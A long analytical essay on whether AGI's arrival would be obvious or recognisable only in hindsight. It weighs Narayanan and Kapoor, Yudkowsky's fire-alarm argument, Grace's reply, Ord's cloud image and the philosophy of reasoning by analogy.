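Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AGI to blend into economic growth of about 2% a year. He said he had looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in GDP figures and could not find them, because new technologies spread so slowly that their effects average out. Patel objected that AGI would be different because it would amount to a vast new supply of labour.

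Even if Karpathy is right about growth, his examples do not support the claim that AGI will be recognised only in hindsight. The iPhone went on sale in June 2007, and people knew this at the time without economic data. A technology can have an exact date and still leave no visible bend in the growth figures. Karpathy's view does count against people who expect to recognise AGI from its economic effects, but if growth shows no bend, later historians will not be able to date AGI that way either.

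The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in 2025 that AI is evolutionary. That would make a sudden break less likely, but many things that developed in small steps, such as aircraft, are easy to recognise.

The AI effect is a more direct reason to expect trouble recognising AGI. People tend to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, as critics did with chess after Deep Blue's victory. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed this up around 1970 by defining intelligence as whatever machines have not done yet. Planning a route and reading handwriting were once research problems in AI, and most people now think of them as ordinary software.

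But the AI effect does not fit the hindsight claim well. If people keep revising their idea of intelligence, they will have no fixed standard to apply in hindsight. They might keep denying that AGI has arrived, or disagree about when it did. Hindsight can settle the matter only if the standard eventually stops changing. People can also guard against the AI effect by writing down their criteria in advance, and then they need not wait for hindsight.

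In the AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor guess that people disagreed about o3 because they were thinking of different kinds of work. The gap between a model's general ability and a useful product varies enormously from one field to another, so a programmer and a nurse could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same model. This explanation does not rely on the AI effect, and such disagreement might persist even if nobody raised the standard for AGI.

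### Dusk and midnight

The claim that no level of ability has special significance raises an old problem about vagueness. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Similarly, if a system that matches people at 90% of cognitive tasks is not AGI, it is hard to believe that matching them at one more task would make it AGI.

Clear cases are still easy to recognise. Dusk has no sharp beginning, but people can tell noon from midnight. A system that could do everything any person can do would be a clear case of AGI, even if nobody could say which earlier system was the first. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the blogger theahura argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. The blogger expects it will, because a developer can pay people to record themselves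 doing any task and then train a model on the recordings.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI may never catch up with people, because people take up new tasks as machines take over old ones. Narayanan adds that improvements in AI also make people more capable, so the relevant comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI. This is a good argument that people will still have jobs, but a poor one that AGI will never arrive, because AGI could be defined by comparison with what people could do without AI's help in 2020, and that standard would not move.

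They could also answer that someone who looks outside at midnight can be certain that night has fallen, but only hours after it fell. How much this delay matters for AGI depends on how long people disagree about whether it has arrived. Suppose that people's standards for AGI range from matching humans at 60% of tasks to matching them at 99%. If the best systems gain 13 percentage points a year, they will take three years to go from the lowest standard to the highest. If they gain two points a year, they will take almost twenty. The claim that AGI's arrival would be obvious might survive three years of disagreement, but not twenty. Because AI is much better at some tasks than others, people will also differ about which tasks to count, so the real period is likely to be longer.

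Vagueness is also a problem for the claim that AGI will be recognised only in hindsight. If vagueness is the main obstacle to dating AGI's arrival, there is no exact date for historians to discover, just as there is no exact moment when night begins. They would know much more about AGI's consequences than people do now, but the boundary would be just as blurred, and they would have to choose a date.

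### An undatable event or a poor label

Some descriptions of an event can be known to be true only afterwards. The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out in 1965 that nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because the name refers to how long the war lasted. They could have known only that a war had begun. Similarly, people will be able to identify "the system that transformed the economy" only after the economy has changed. "A system that can do most office work as well as a professional" is more like "a war", because people could recognise it at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that nobody could date AGI's arrival at the time, but only if the term means something like "the system that transformed the economy". Otherwise, they have shown that people expect too much to follow from the label.

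Astronomers use three definitions of dusk, so nobody needs to decide which one is the real start of the night. Civil twilight ends when the centre of the sun is 6 degrees below the horizon, nautical twilight at 12 degrees, and astronomical twilight at 18 degrees. Anyone can calculate each time to the minute, years in advance.

In his keynote, Narayanan recommends something similar for AI. He compares AI researchers to explorers sailing for Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands from far away but need separate names as they get closer. He separates recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argues that none implies any of the others. In one sense, he agrees with people who say AGI is already here. He thinks existing models are capable enough to transform the economy over a couple of decades, as people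 deal with obstacles such as unreliability, regulation and a lack of specialist knowledge.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 essay, in which he and Kapoor wrote that people could meaningfully judge a system to be AGI only in retrospect. In the keynote, he judged that existing systems could transform the economy, though they had not yet done so. He might reply that this was a forecast, which only later events could confirm. That is true, but hindsight would then make people more confident in a judgement they could already make.

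Their work therefore fits better with the view that "AGI" is a poor label than with the view that its arrival cannot be dated. They could accept this without giving up much. They advise businesses and governments not to change their plans just because a company declares that it has built AGI, and a poor label is enough to justify that advice.

### The exception for recursive self-improvement

In the AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI could speed up AI research without limit. They expected constraints such as the cost of computing, the need for real-world data and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. But they accepted that they could be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement might then cause some discontinuities in AI's impact, even if most of its uses spread slowly. They therefore wanted early-warning systems for recursive self-improvement. They did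 not think this affected their view of AGI, since a system might meet a definition of AGI while being far from improving itself, or might improve itself while being far from meeting the definition.

The exception has since become more prominent in their work, though their basic view has not changed. In July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls recursive self-improvement a "milestone", a word Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to apply to AGI. In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL, a research organisation whose first agenda question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still expect human and organisational change to determine how fast society transforms. Narayanan also defended the normal-technology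 view in October, in the Ezra Klein Show episode "Intelligence Isn't Power".

Some evidence of acceleration appeared in the same month as STABL. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

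Narayanan would probably reply that benchmarks mostly consist of tasks whose answers a program can check. He already expects AI to improve quickly at those, but he doubts that the same methods will produce the judgement and creativity that open-ended research requires. His team's experiments can test this reply, which will be much less convincing if expert reviewers begin to accept the papers that agents write.

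Recursive self-improvement may also lack a clear starting date. Narayanan points out that the term could mean an automated search through small changes to a model's design, which researchers have been doing for years, or it could mean replacing the ideas of hundreds of thousands of researchers. A company could announce that it had achieved recursive self-improvement at any point between these. But if the process did lead to a rapid increase in ability, people might still disagree about the month it began, but within a year or two they could be sure that machines had overtaken them.

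## The case that AGI would be unprecedented but easy to miss

A year or two of argument about whether AGI had arrived would do little harm if its effects took decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If the effects came within months, people might still be arguing when it was too late to prepare. Some writers who think AGI would be unprecedented but not obvious on arrival fear this outcome.

The best-known argument for this view is in Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was replying to people who thought it was too early to work on making AGI safe. He argued that they were in effect waiting for an event that would show everyone AGI was close, and that no such event would come.

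### What a fire alarm does

Yudkowsky thinks that a fire alarm is more important for creating common knowledge than for telling people there is a fire. Most alarms are false, and smoke coming from under a door is better evidence, yet people who hesitate over smoke will leave when an alarm rings. In his view, this is because everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without risking looking foolish. People who stay put when they see smoke may believe they are unsure about the fire, when they are mainly unsure what the others will think of them.

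Yudkowsky expects signs of AGI to be ambiguous, like smoke, because people can always argue about what an AI achievement means. One reason is a selection effect. Researchers do not know in advance how much intelligence a task requires, and some tasks turn out to have shortcuts, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Deep Blue's victory, for example, mostly showed how far narrow methods could go in chess. The AI effect, the tendency to discount a task once machines can do it, is therefore partly reasonable. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players at Go, was better evidence of progress because its methods were more general, but anyone could still reply that Go had turned out to be easy too.

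Some leading researchers had published criteria for believing that AGI was near, and he thought these would be met too late or never. One was being able to see how to build AGI with existing tools, but by then somebody else might have built it. Another was their own work no longer feeling difficult, but companies pay researchers to do whatever is still difficult. The last was being impressed by a machine's intelligence in conversation, and he thought such a machine might already be an AGI. Modern chatbots meet that criterion for many people, who still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

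*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, a short explainer, gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm. The medal would have worked as one if people had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, but no such agreement existed.

The argument so far concerns advance warning. Yudkowsky predicted that there would be no fire alarm "that is not an actual running AGI", which leaves open whether AGI itself would serve as one. The selection effect applies to arrival as well. Even if people agreed on a test for AGI, the first system to pass might have used a shortcut, so a sceptic could reasonably doubt the result. A large effect on the world might remove that doubt, but perhaps too late for anyone to prepare.

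### The smoke experiment

Yudkowsky's evidence about smoke comes from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Participants filled in questionnaires in a waiting room while smoke came in through a vent. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported it. Others sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires, and only 10% reported it, according to Macmillan's textbook account.

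The experimenters also ran eight groups of three real participants. If each person had behaved as people did when alone, the chance that none of the three would report the smoke would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or less than 2%. But nobody reported it in five of the eight groups. Only one of the 24 participants reported it within the first four minutes, according to a passage from the original paper quoted in a comment on *Beyond fire alarms*.

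The participants who stayed said they had decided that the smoke did not come from a fire, not that they had been embarrassed. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two, in different groups, suggested a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley thought that people had taken each other's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. This differs from Yudkowsky's explanation, and the difference matters for AGI. An anonymous survey could reveal fears that experts were hiding, but if experts find each other's calm reassuring, even their honest answers would be too calm.

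Unlike the participants, experts also have years rather than minutes, and they can discuss the evidence and publish their conclusions. Latané and Darley also thought that people in groups feel less responsible because they assume somebody else will act, as FORRT's *Bystander Effect* explains. An institution can counter this by making it somebody's job to raise the alarm.

Yudkowsky's evidence that experts behave like the participants is an anecdote. At a conference, most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two others kept quiet. He asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists gave tentative answers, one of which was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. He concluded that their confidence did not rest on any model of progress. But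 a person can have good reasons for a long-range forecast without being able to make short-range ones, just as someone in September can know that winter is still some way off without knowing whether it will rain on a given day in October.

The psychologist Stalder re-examined earlier studies of bystanders and found that when they could communicate only in limited ways, victims were more likely to get help from a group than from one person. Each person is less likely to help when others are present, but a group contains more people who might. By the same reasoning, in a field with thousands of researchers, somebody will almost certainly speak up if AGI arrives. But while a victim needs only one helper, AGI's arrival would be obvious only if competent observers agreed on it. If different researchers announce AGI in different years, everyone else still has to decide which of them to believe.

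### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), who has led several large surveys of AI researchers, doubts that fire alarms work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with calm actors stayed in the room even though a smoke alarm was ringing. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks alarms help mostly by waking people, by making an unbearable noise, or because someone in authority has ordered everyone to leave when they ring.

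Grace thinks concern usually grows in steps. For example, when there might be a fire, one person asks whether anyone can smell smoke, another goes to look, and the group becomes more worried or less. Concern about recombinant DNA grew this way. A few scientists worried about some experiments, others opposed them, and the worry led to the Asilomar conference. Grace knows of no single event that made everyone take the concern seriously.

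Grace also questions what the experiment shows. There was no fire, so the groups that did nothing were right. And people hesitate in company even when they have nothing to fear. She expects she would find it similarly hard to get up from a questionnaire if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window, which suggests that people dislike standing out, whether or not they would look frightened.

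A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* accepts that alarms are rare but thinks their rarity is the problem. The commenter asks why Covid became so bad, and why the Challenger disaster happened, if people can respond well to risks without an alarm. Engineers did warn against launching the Challenger space shuttle in cold weather the night before it broke up, but their managers overruled them.

Grace's most useful point is that people build fire alarms, so they could build one for AI. They could choose measurable benchmarks before any system reaches them, and persuade some authority to commit to particular precautions when one does. Yudkowsky doubts this would work because he expects everyone who proposes an alarm to propose a different one. But a company or government can adopt a trigger for its own conduct without everyone else agreeing on it.

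### The warnings since 2023

Yudkowsky predicted that the heads of major AI research groups would still be dismissing fears of catastrophe when AGI was almost complete. But in May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Ord's *Broad Timelines* quotes Amodei's January 2025 forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Over five years, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five. Some prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, kept dismissing the danger, but Yudkowsky was wrong about most of the leading companies. Grace's account, in which concern grows in steps, fits these events better.

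His broader prediction, that no sign would produce agreement, has held up well. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner notes that people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and concludes that expecting to know it when we see it is "patently not working".

These two results suggest that fear of looking foolish was not the main cause of disagreement. Once the heads of leading companies were predicting AGI within a few years, other people could agree without embarrassment. The disagreement remained, probably because the evidence was still ambiguous and because people could dismiss AI companies' warnings as advertising.

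### Ord's cloud

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares this ambiguity to hiking up a mountain into a cloud. From below, the hikers can see the cloud and talk about what it will be like inside. Hours later they notice a faint haze. It thickens until they can see only ten metres, then nine, then eight, and they cannot say when they entered the cloud. Later the haze clears, and they all agree that they are above it. The cloud represents AGI, and the clear air above it represents superintelligence. In March 2026 Ord thought it was "already getting a bit misty".

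People may feel sure that they would recognise AGI only because they first pictured it when it was far off. Hikers in a valley likewise see a clear edge on a cloud because they are too far away to see the haze around it. Someone who imagined AGI in 1997 was comparing a chess program with a humanlike mind, and the difference was enormous. Someone in 2026 compares each new model with the one before it, and the differences are much smaller.

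Ord does not think this makes the concept useless. His hikers sensibly rope themselves together before they reach the cloud, even though they will not know exactly when they enter it. His image also gives less support to the idea that people would miss AGI than some retellings suggest. In Brain Lenses' *Ord Clouds*, it is never obvious to the hikers that they are in the cloud, whereas in Ord's version it is clear that they were inside it at some point.

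The novelist Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, takes this position about AI itself. He is confident that AGI has arrived but writes that "When exactly it arrived, we'll never know". This conflicts with both the hindsight claim and the obviousness claim. A historian might again see a sharp edge from a distance, but for the same reason as the hikers in the valley.

### Stronger models inside companies

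Ord's hikers walk together, but AI companies have stronger models than the public does. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether they could break down. The proof shows that they can, because a fluid that starts at rest and is acted on by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", the model the company was then selling.

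OpenAI began training the internal model on 28 August. On 1 September it set groups of AI agents to work on several open problems. The agents could run code and send each other messages. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof on 5 September, after about 88 hours. Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

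The public learned of the proof three days after the agents found it. OpenAI decided how long to wait, and it said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of progress. A company with a reason for secrecy could have kept both the proof and the model to itself for much longer.

OpenAI discovered this ability partly by luck. It started the project because the model's benchmark scores had jumped, but also because of a garbled rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. According to a blog post by Willison (2026), the rumour began after Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, made a breakthrough on related problems in August with the help of AI. They had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI believed they had solved Navier–Stokes itself, and learned otherwise only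 when it contacted them after finishing its own proof.

Yudkowsky had argued that progress depends on the people who know most, while everyone else judges it by their own knowledge. The Navier–Stokes case supports this, but it also shows how little the leading developers may know about each other's results. They may not know everything their own models can do either, because an ability can go unnoticed until someone thinks to test it. An AGI could therefore exist for a while before even its builders recognised it.

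The proof was unmistakable evidence of mathematical ability, but it could not show by itself that the model was general. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the proof also started an argument about whether researchers could safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. OpenAI said that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the two mathematicians' work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models.

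### Preparing without agreement

Like many defenders of the claim that AGI's arrival would be obvious, Yudkowsky believes AGI could change the world suddenly. He gives substantial probability to a scenario in which outsiders see little until something like Hiroshima happens, after which everyone would know that AGI existed. Unlike those defenders, he thinks this knowledge might come too late to be useful.

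Ord, like Narayanan and Kapoor, believes that no announcement will settle whether AGI has arrived. They conclude that governments and businesses need not change their plans when a company declares AGI, while he concludes that people should start preparing before anyone can confirm it. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that if astronomers knew aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Ord also imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor cannot ignore that risk just because the volcano will probably not erupt.

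These opposite conclusions follow mainly from different expectations about how quickly the effects will come. Suppose people recognise AGI two years after it arrives and then need five years to prepare. They will be ready 23 years early if its major effects take thirty years, but six years late if they take one. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of recursive self-improvement for much the same reason.

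People can prepare early for AGI without assuming that it is imminent. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives it an 80% chance of arriving between three and 100 years from now. He therefore recommends some precautions against an early arrival alongside projects that take many years to produce benefits, such as founding a research field. Grace advises against rushing to work on AI safety merely because no alarm will ever ring. She suggests that people judge the evidence they already have, and allow for the possibility that their friends' calm has influenced them.

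Yudkowsky's argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI is unique. He argues that experts will not see AGI coming partly by citing the builders of the first aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor, who misjudged how close they were. If past technologies are no guide to AGI, they can't show how easily people would overlook it. He could reply that flight and fission were much simpler cases, so experts are even more likely to misjudge AGI. But that reply assumes that AGI resembles aeroplanes and reactors in at least one respect.

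## Can past technologies tell us about a new one?

AGI could differ from aeroplanes and reactors in most ways and still, like them, be easy to overlook. Nearly everyone in this dispute makes such comparisons, so their arguments depend heavily on when one similarity between two things is a reason to expect another. Philosophers of science have studied that question, mostly with examples from physics and biology.

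### What makes an analogy good

An argument by analogy starts from features that two things share and infers that they share another. Such an argument can't be judged by counting the similarities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "has the same length as" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that line segments of the same length do.

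In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a causal requirement for inferring a feature of one case by analogy with a better-known case. The features the two cases share must be causally related, in the better-known case, to the inferred feature. There must also be no strong reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the other case, and the two cases must not differ in anything essential. For example, physicists once modeled heat on the flow of fluids. Hesse thought this analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

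Her requirement is slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path. He inferred that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no cause that linked the twelve properties to this attraction. Paul Bartha's more recent account therefore allows other clear connections, such as a mathematical proof. Bartha then asks whether the two cases have a critical difference, one that would break the connection.

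A closer resemblance can weaken an argument by analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Ancient Mars was warmer than Mars is today, so it resembled Antarctica less. But cold hinders life, so the Antarctic microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than for life there now.

People also use analogies to argue either that an idea is worth testing or that it is probably true. Franklin was arguing for a test when he wrote "Let the experiment be made." A forecaster who says that AGI will probably take decades to spread is making a claim about likelihood, which is harder to support with an analogy. Easwaran, in a review of Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, notes that people typically use analogies in areas they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. AGI is one of those areas, so an analogy can often show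 that an outcome is worth preparing for, but can seldom show how likely it is.

### Electricity and the bomb

One argument by analogy is that AGI will take decades to spread because electricity did. Both are useful in almost every industry and require businesses to reorganise. The argument passes Hesse's test only if these shared features caused electricity's slow spread, and to some extent they did. Many factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came when they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the work. This took time because they needed power stations and wiring, had money tied up in old equipment, and had to work out what a better factory would look like.

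Some of these causes would be weaker for AGI. Offices already have computers and internet connections, although companies would still have to build data centres. The biggest difference is that an AGI could do whatever a good management consultant does, including working out how a company should reorganise to use it. A motor could not advise a factory owner on where to put it. Expecting AGI to spread slowly because managers will be slow to learn therefore overlooks what Bartha would call a critical difference.

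Other causes of delay would remain. An owner would have to trust the advice, staff might resist it, and a regulator might take years to approve a new medical device however quickly an AGI designed it. The analogy therefore supports the narrower conclusion that AGI would spread slowly wherever law, trust or physical equipment causes delay. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is better than the slogan about electricity because they name causes of this kind. Their critics need to show that these causes would no longer slow AGI's spread, not just that AGI, unlike electricity, can think. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, likewise treats a difference as no threat to an analogy if it is causally irrelevant.

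The same test applies to the inference "everyone knew that the bomb worked, so everyone will know that AGI has arrived". Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), point out that physicists had worked out the principles of nuclear fission before the project began, which left a difficult but clear problem. By contrast, researchers did not understand the principles of intelligence, or even agree on how they would know that they had built AGI. AGI might be just as important as the bomb, but the bomb was easy to recognise because it had an agreed test with a visible result, not because it was important.

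One of Martin and Halina's five differences between the Manhattan Project and AI development has since disappeared. They wrote that the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in modern money and that no AI project came near that, but AI companies have now spent far more. There is still no agreed test for AGI. Martin and Halina thought the electrical grid was a better comparison, because people built it piecemeal and its effects were "pervasive, but diffuse".

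### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether history could say anything useful about advanced AI. Both expected it to matter enormously. Hanson took an outside view, and classed the arrival of machine intelligence with the few events that had permanently changed the rate of growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he had divided human history into hunting, farming and industry, and found that each seemed to grow over a hundred times faster than the one before. He later added the growth of animal brains. These are his figures as Yudkowsky later quoted them, with the speed-ups worked out from the doubling times:

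| Growth mode | Began around | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industry | 1730 | 58 years at first, now about 15 | about 57 times, using the current figure |

Hanson predicted from this pattern that the economy would double every week or two in the next mode. Applying the speed-ups in the table to a doubling time of 15 years gives a range of three weeks to three months. The estimate is sensitive to small choices, and the rows measure different things, such as the size of brains and the number of hunters. But any of these doubling times would be an enormous change.

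Comparing AI with past technologies can lead to a bold forecast. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that most innovations, including writing and computers, don't change the growth rate of the era in which they occur. He also observed that each change of era took less time than the previous economy had needed to double. Farming took a few millennia to become established, and industry a few centuries. If the pattern continued, the next change would take less than 15 years. People might then be certain within a decade or so that something extraordinary had happened, but they could still disagree about the year it began.

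In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), Yudkowsky objected to reasoning by analogy, comparing it to the magical belief that pouring water on the ground brings rain because the two look alike. A computer chip adds numbers because its designers understood addition and arranged the transistors to carry it out. It would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. He thought people should ask how a thing works inside, and rely on resemblance only when the cases come from the same underlying process.

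His main example was the neural network, a program made of many simple connected units and loosely inspired by the brain. He wrote that expecting such a network to think because brains do was "science by voodoo doll". Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and a later commenter on the post said the passage "has aged poorly". Yudkowsky could fairly say that a resemblance to the brain still does not explain why the networks work. But researchers who took the resemblance seriously were right to try, as Franklin was with lightning, even though they could not have given the explanation he asked for.

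Later that year, in *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky described when he would trust a trend, using the example of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The trend had held for decades, but human engineers had produced it, thinking at the same speed throughout. If minds a million times faster took over the work, they could do ten million years of thinking in ten years, and it would be odd for chips to keep improving at exactly the old rate. Yudkowsky predicted only that progress would speed up, not by how much, because he did not think he understood intelligence well enough to give a number.

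A commenter replied that computers already helped design chips, and that engineers needed more of this help with each generation just to keep the doubling time the same. This is a good reason to doubt the size of the speed-up. It is also an argument about causes, so the commenter accepted Yudkowsky's method but disputed his result.

Hanson answered in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008) that no feature is deep or superficial in itself. A hammer's colour does not affect how hard it hits, but it matters to someone who wants to hang the hammer on a wall. The creation of machine minds would differ from everything before it, he wrote, but "that does not mean that nothing before is informative about it". He thought the relevant features were those used in the economics of innovation and growth, while Yudkowsky preferred to think in terms of optimisation, meaning how powerfully a process searches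 for good designs.

This agrees with Hesse and Bartha, who also judge a similarity by its relevance to a particular conclusion. But it leaves Hanson with more to explain. Yudkowsky asked why the earlier transitions happened and whether the same causes were still operating. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson described the pattern "whatever may have been the key innovations" behind it. Elsewhere he said he had tried to interpret the pattern in terms of deeper causes. Without an explanation of those causes, the growth figures show only that another transition is worth taking seriously.

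### Reference class tennis

In a 2005 mailing-list exchange about the outside view, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant suggested a reference class for events that supposedly resemble nothing else. Researchers could collect past predictions of such events and check how often they came true. Another participant replied that if no reference class is obvious, "you can't make one up and call that an 'outside view'".

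The suggestion is clever because it treats the uniqueness claim as historical data. Many people have wrongly said that the old rules no longer applied, as investors did during the dotcom boom. But the researchers would have to decide which predictions to include. The success rate would be near zero for religious prophecies but fairly high for physicists' 1939 warnings about atomic weapons.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, used the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side picks its own comparison. One opponent had grouped belief in an intelligence explosion with beliefs that a new world was coming, which had supposedly always been false. Hanson grouped the explosion itself with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a comparison, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Whatever happened,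 someone could say afterwards that it had resembled their own examples all along.

The classes also differ on whether AGI would be obvious:

| Reference class | What it suggests about AGI | What it suggests about recognising it |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of a new world | It will not come | Believers may announce it anyway |
| Farming and industry | Growth will become many times faster | The change will be plain, but its start will be blurred |
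| The origin of life and of human design | One system may improve itself very quickly | These cases had no observers, or none who left records |
| Electricity and computing | It will take decades to spread | People will see the effects gradually |
| Nuclear weapons | It will arrive suddenly | Everyone will know at once |

Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works well for some problems. In one study, students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished. A new essay is much like the old ones, and the same habits produce the delay. He compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many of the balls in it. A forecaster who compares AGI with three or four events spread over millions of years does not have a large set of similar cases.

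Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had treated a single growth estimate as his whole case, and said he had considered many other arguments. He also said that inside and outside views differ only by degree. He was probably right about that, because choosing a reference class already requires some idea of how things work, and predicting from causes requires past observations of their effects.

Forecasters can choose comparisons more fairly by stating their criteria for including a case before they look at the results, and then including every case that fits. This would prevent much of the selective use of analogies in debates about AI. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may compare training it to raising a chimpanzee, which can be charming when young and violent as an adult. Comparing it to raising a golden retriever would suggest the opposite. Choosing between these analogies requires some evidence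 about how AI systems develop, and anyone who has that evidence has little need for either analogy.

A reference class can also become obsolete for some purposes and not others. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) argues that people should stop judging their ambitions by what earlier people achieved without AI, because work that once took a lifetime might soon take months. A mathematician commented that AI sped up their work by a factor of 1.25 at best. By September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem within days, old figures for how long a proof takes were clearly a poor guide to how long a new one would take. But the post accepts that a new business can still fail to find customers, so old business failure rates may still be somewhat useful. It also cites writing, the industrial revolution and computers as earlier occasions when people had to abandon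 their expectations, and those occasions form a reference class too.

### Physics instead of trends

Some people who think AGI is unprecedented would replace analogies with theory, and nuclear weapons are their best example. Someone in 1935 trying to estimate how powerful a future bomb might be would have learned little from the history of explosives, because chemists had only roughly doubled the energy released per kilogram over the previous century. Tables of atomic masses would have been much more useful. A uranium nucleus has about a thousandth more mass than the fragments it can split into. By Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*², splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium would release 0.001 × (3 × 10⁸)², or about 9 × 10¹³, joules. This is about as much energy as 20,000 tonnes of TNT releases.

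The example shows that people can sometimes know that a technology would be extraordinary before they have seen one like it. But they could calculate from the masses only how much energy was available, not whether anyone could release it. That became clear only after chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938 and physicists found that each split freed neutrons that could cause more splits. The calculation also depended on past evidence, namely measured masses and tested laws. It succeeded because those laws would also operate inside the bomb, which is the kind of causal connection that Hesse required. The example is therefore a reason to prefer causes to trends when using evidence from the past.

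To make a similar argument about AGI, someone would need a theory that took facts about a system's design and calculated what the system could do. Nobody has one, although several ideas supply a part of it:

- Landauer's principle sets the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A computer using 20 watts, about as much as a brain, could therefore erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. But nobody knows how many of these operations a scientist's work requires.
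- Scaling laws relate a language model's errors in predicting text to its size, its data and the computing power that its developers used. They are often accurate, but researchers fit them to earlier models, so they are closer to the trend in explosives than to the table of masses. They also do not show which new tasks a model with fewer errors will be able to do.
- Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have defined intelligence mathematically as average success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Nobody can calculate this exactly, and nothing on the scale marks the human level.

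The best physical argument is about speed. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, repeat Bostrom's point that transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons. We can conclude without an analogy that an AI might think faster than a person, and that its owners could copy it. These are good reasons to expect AGI to be unusual, but they don't establish which design would be the first AGI.

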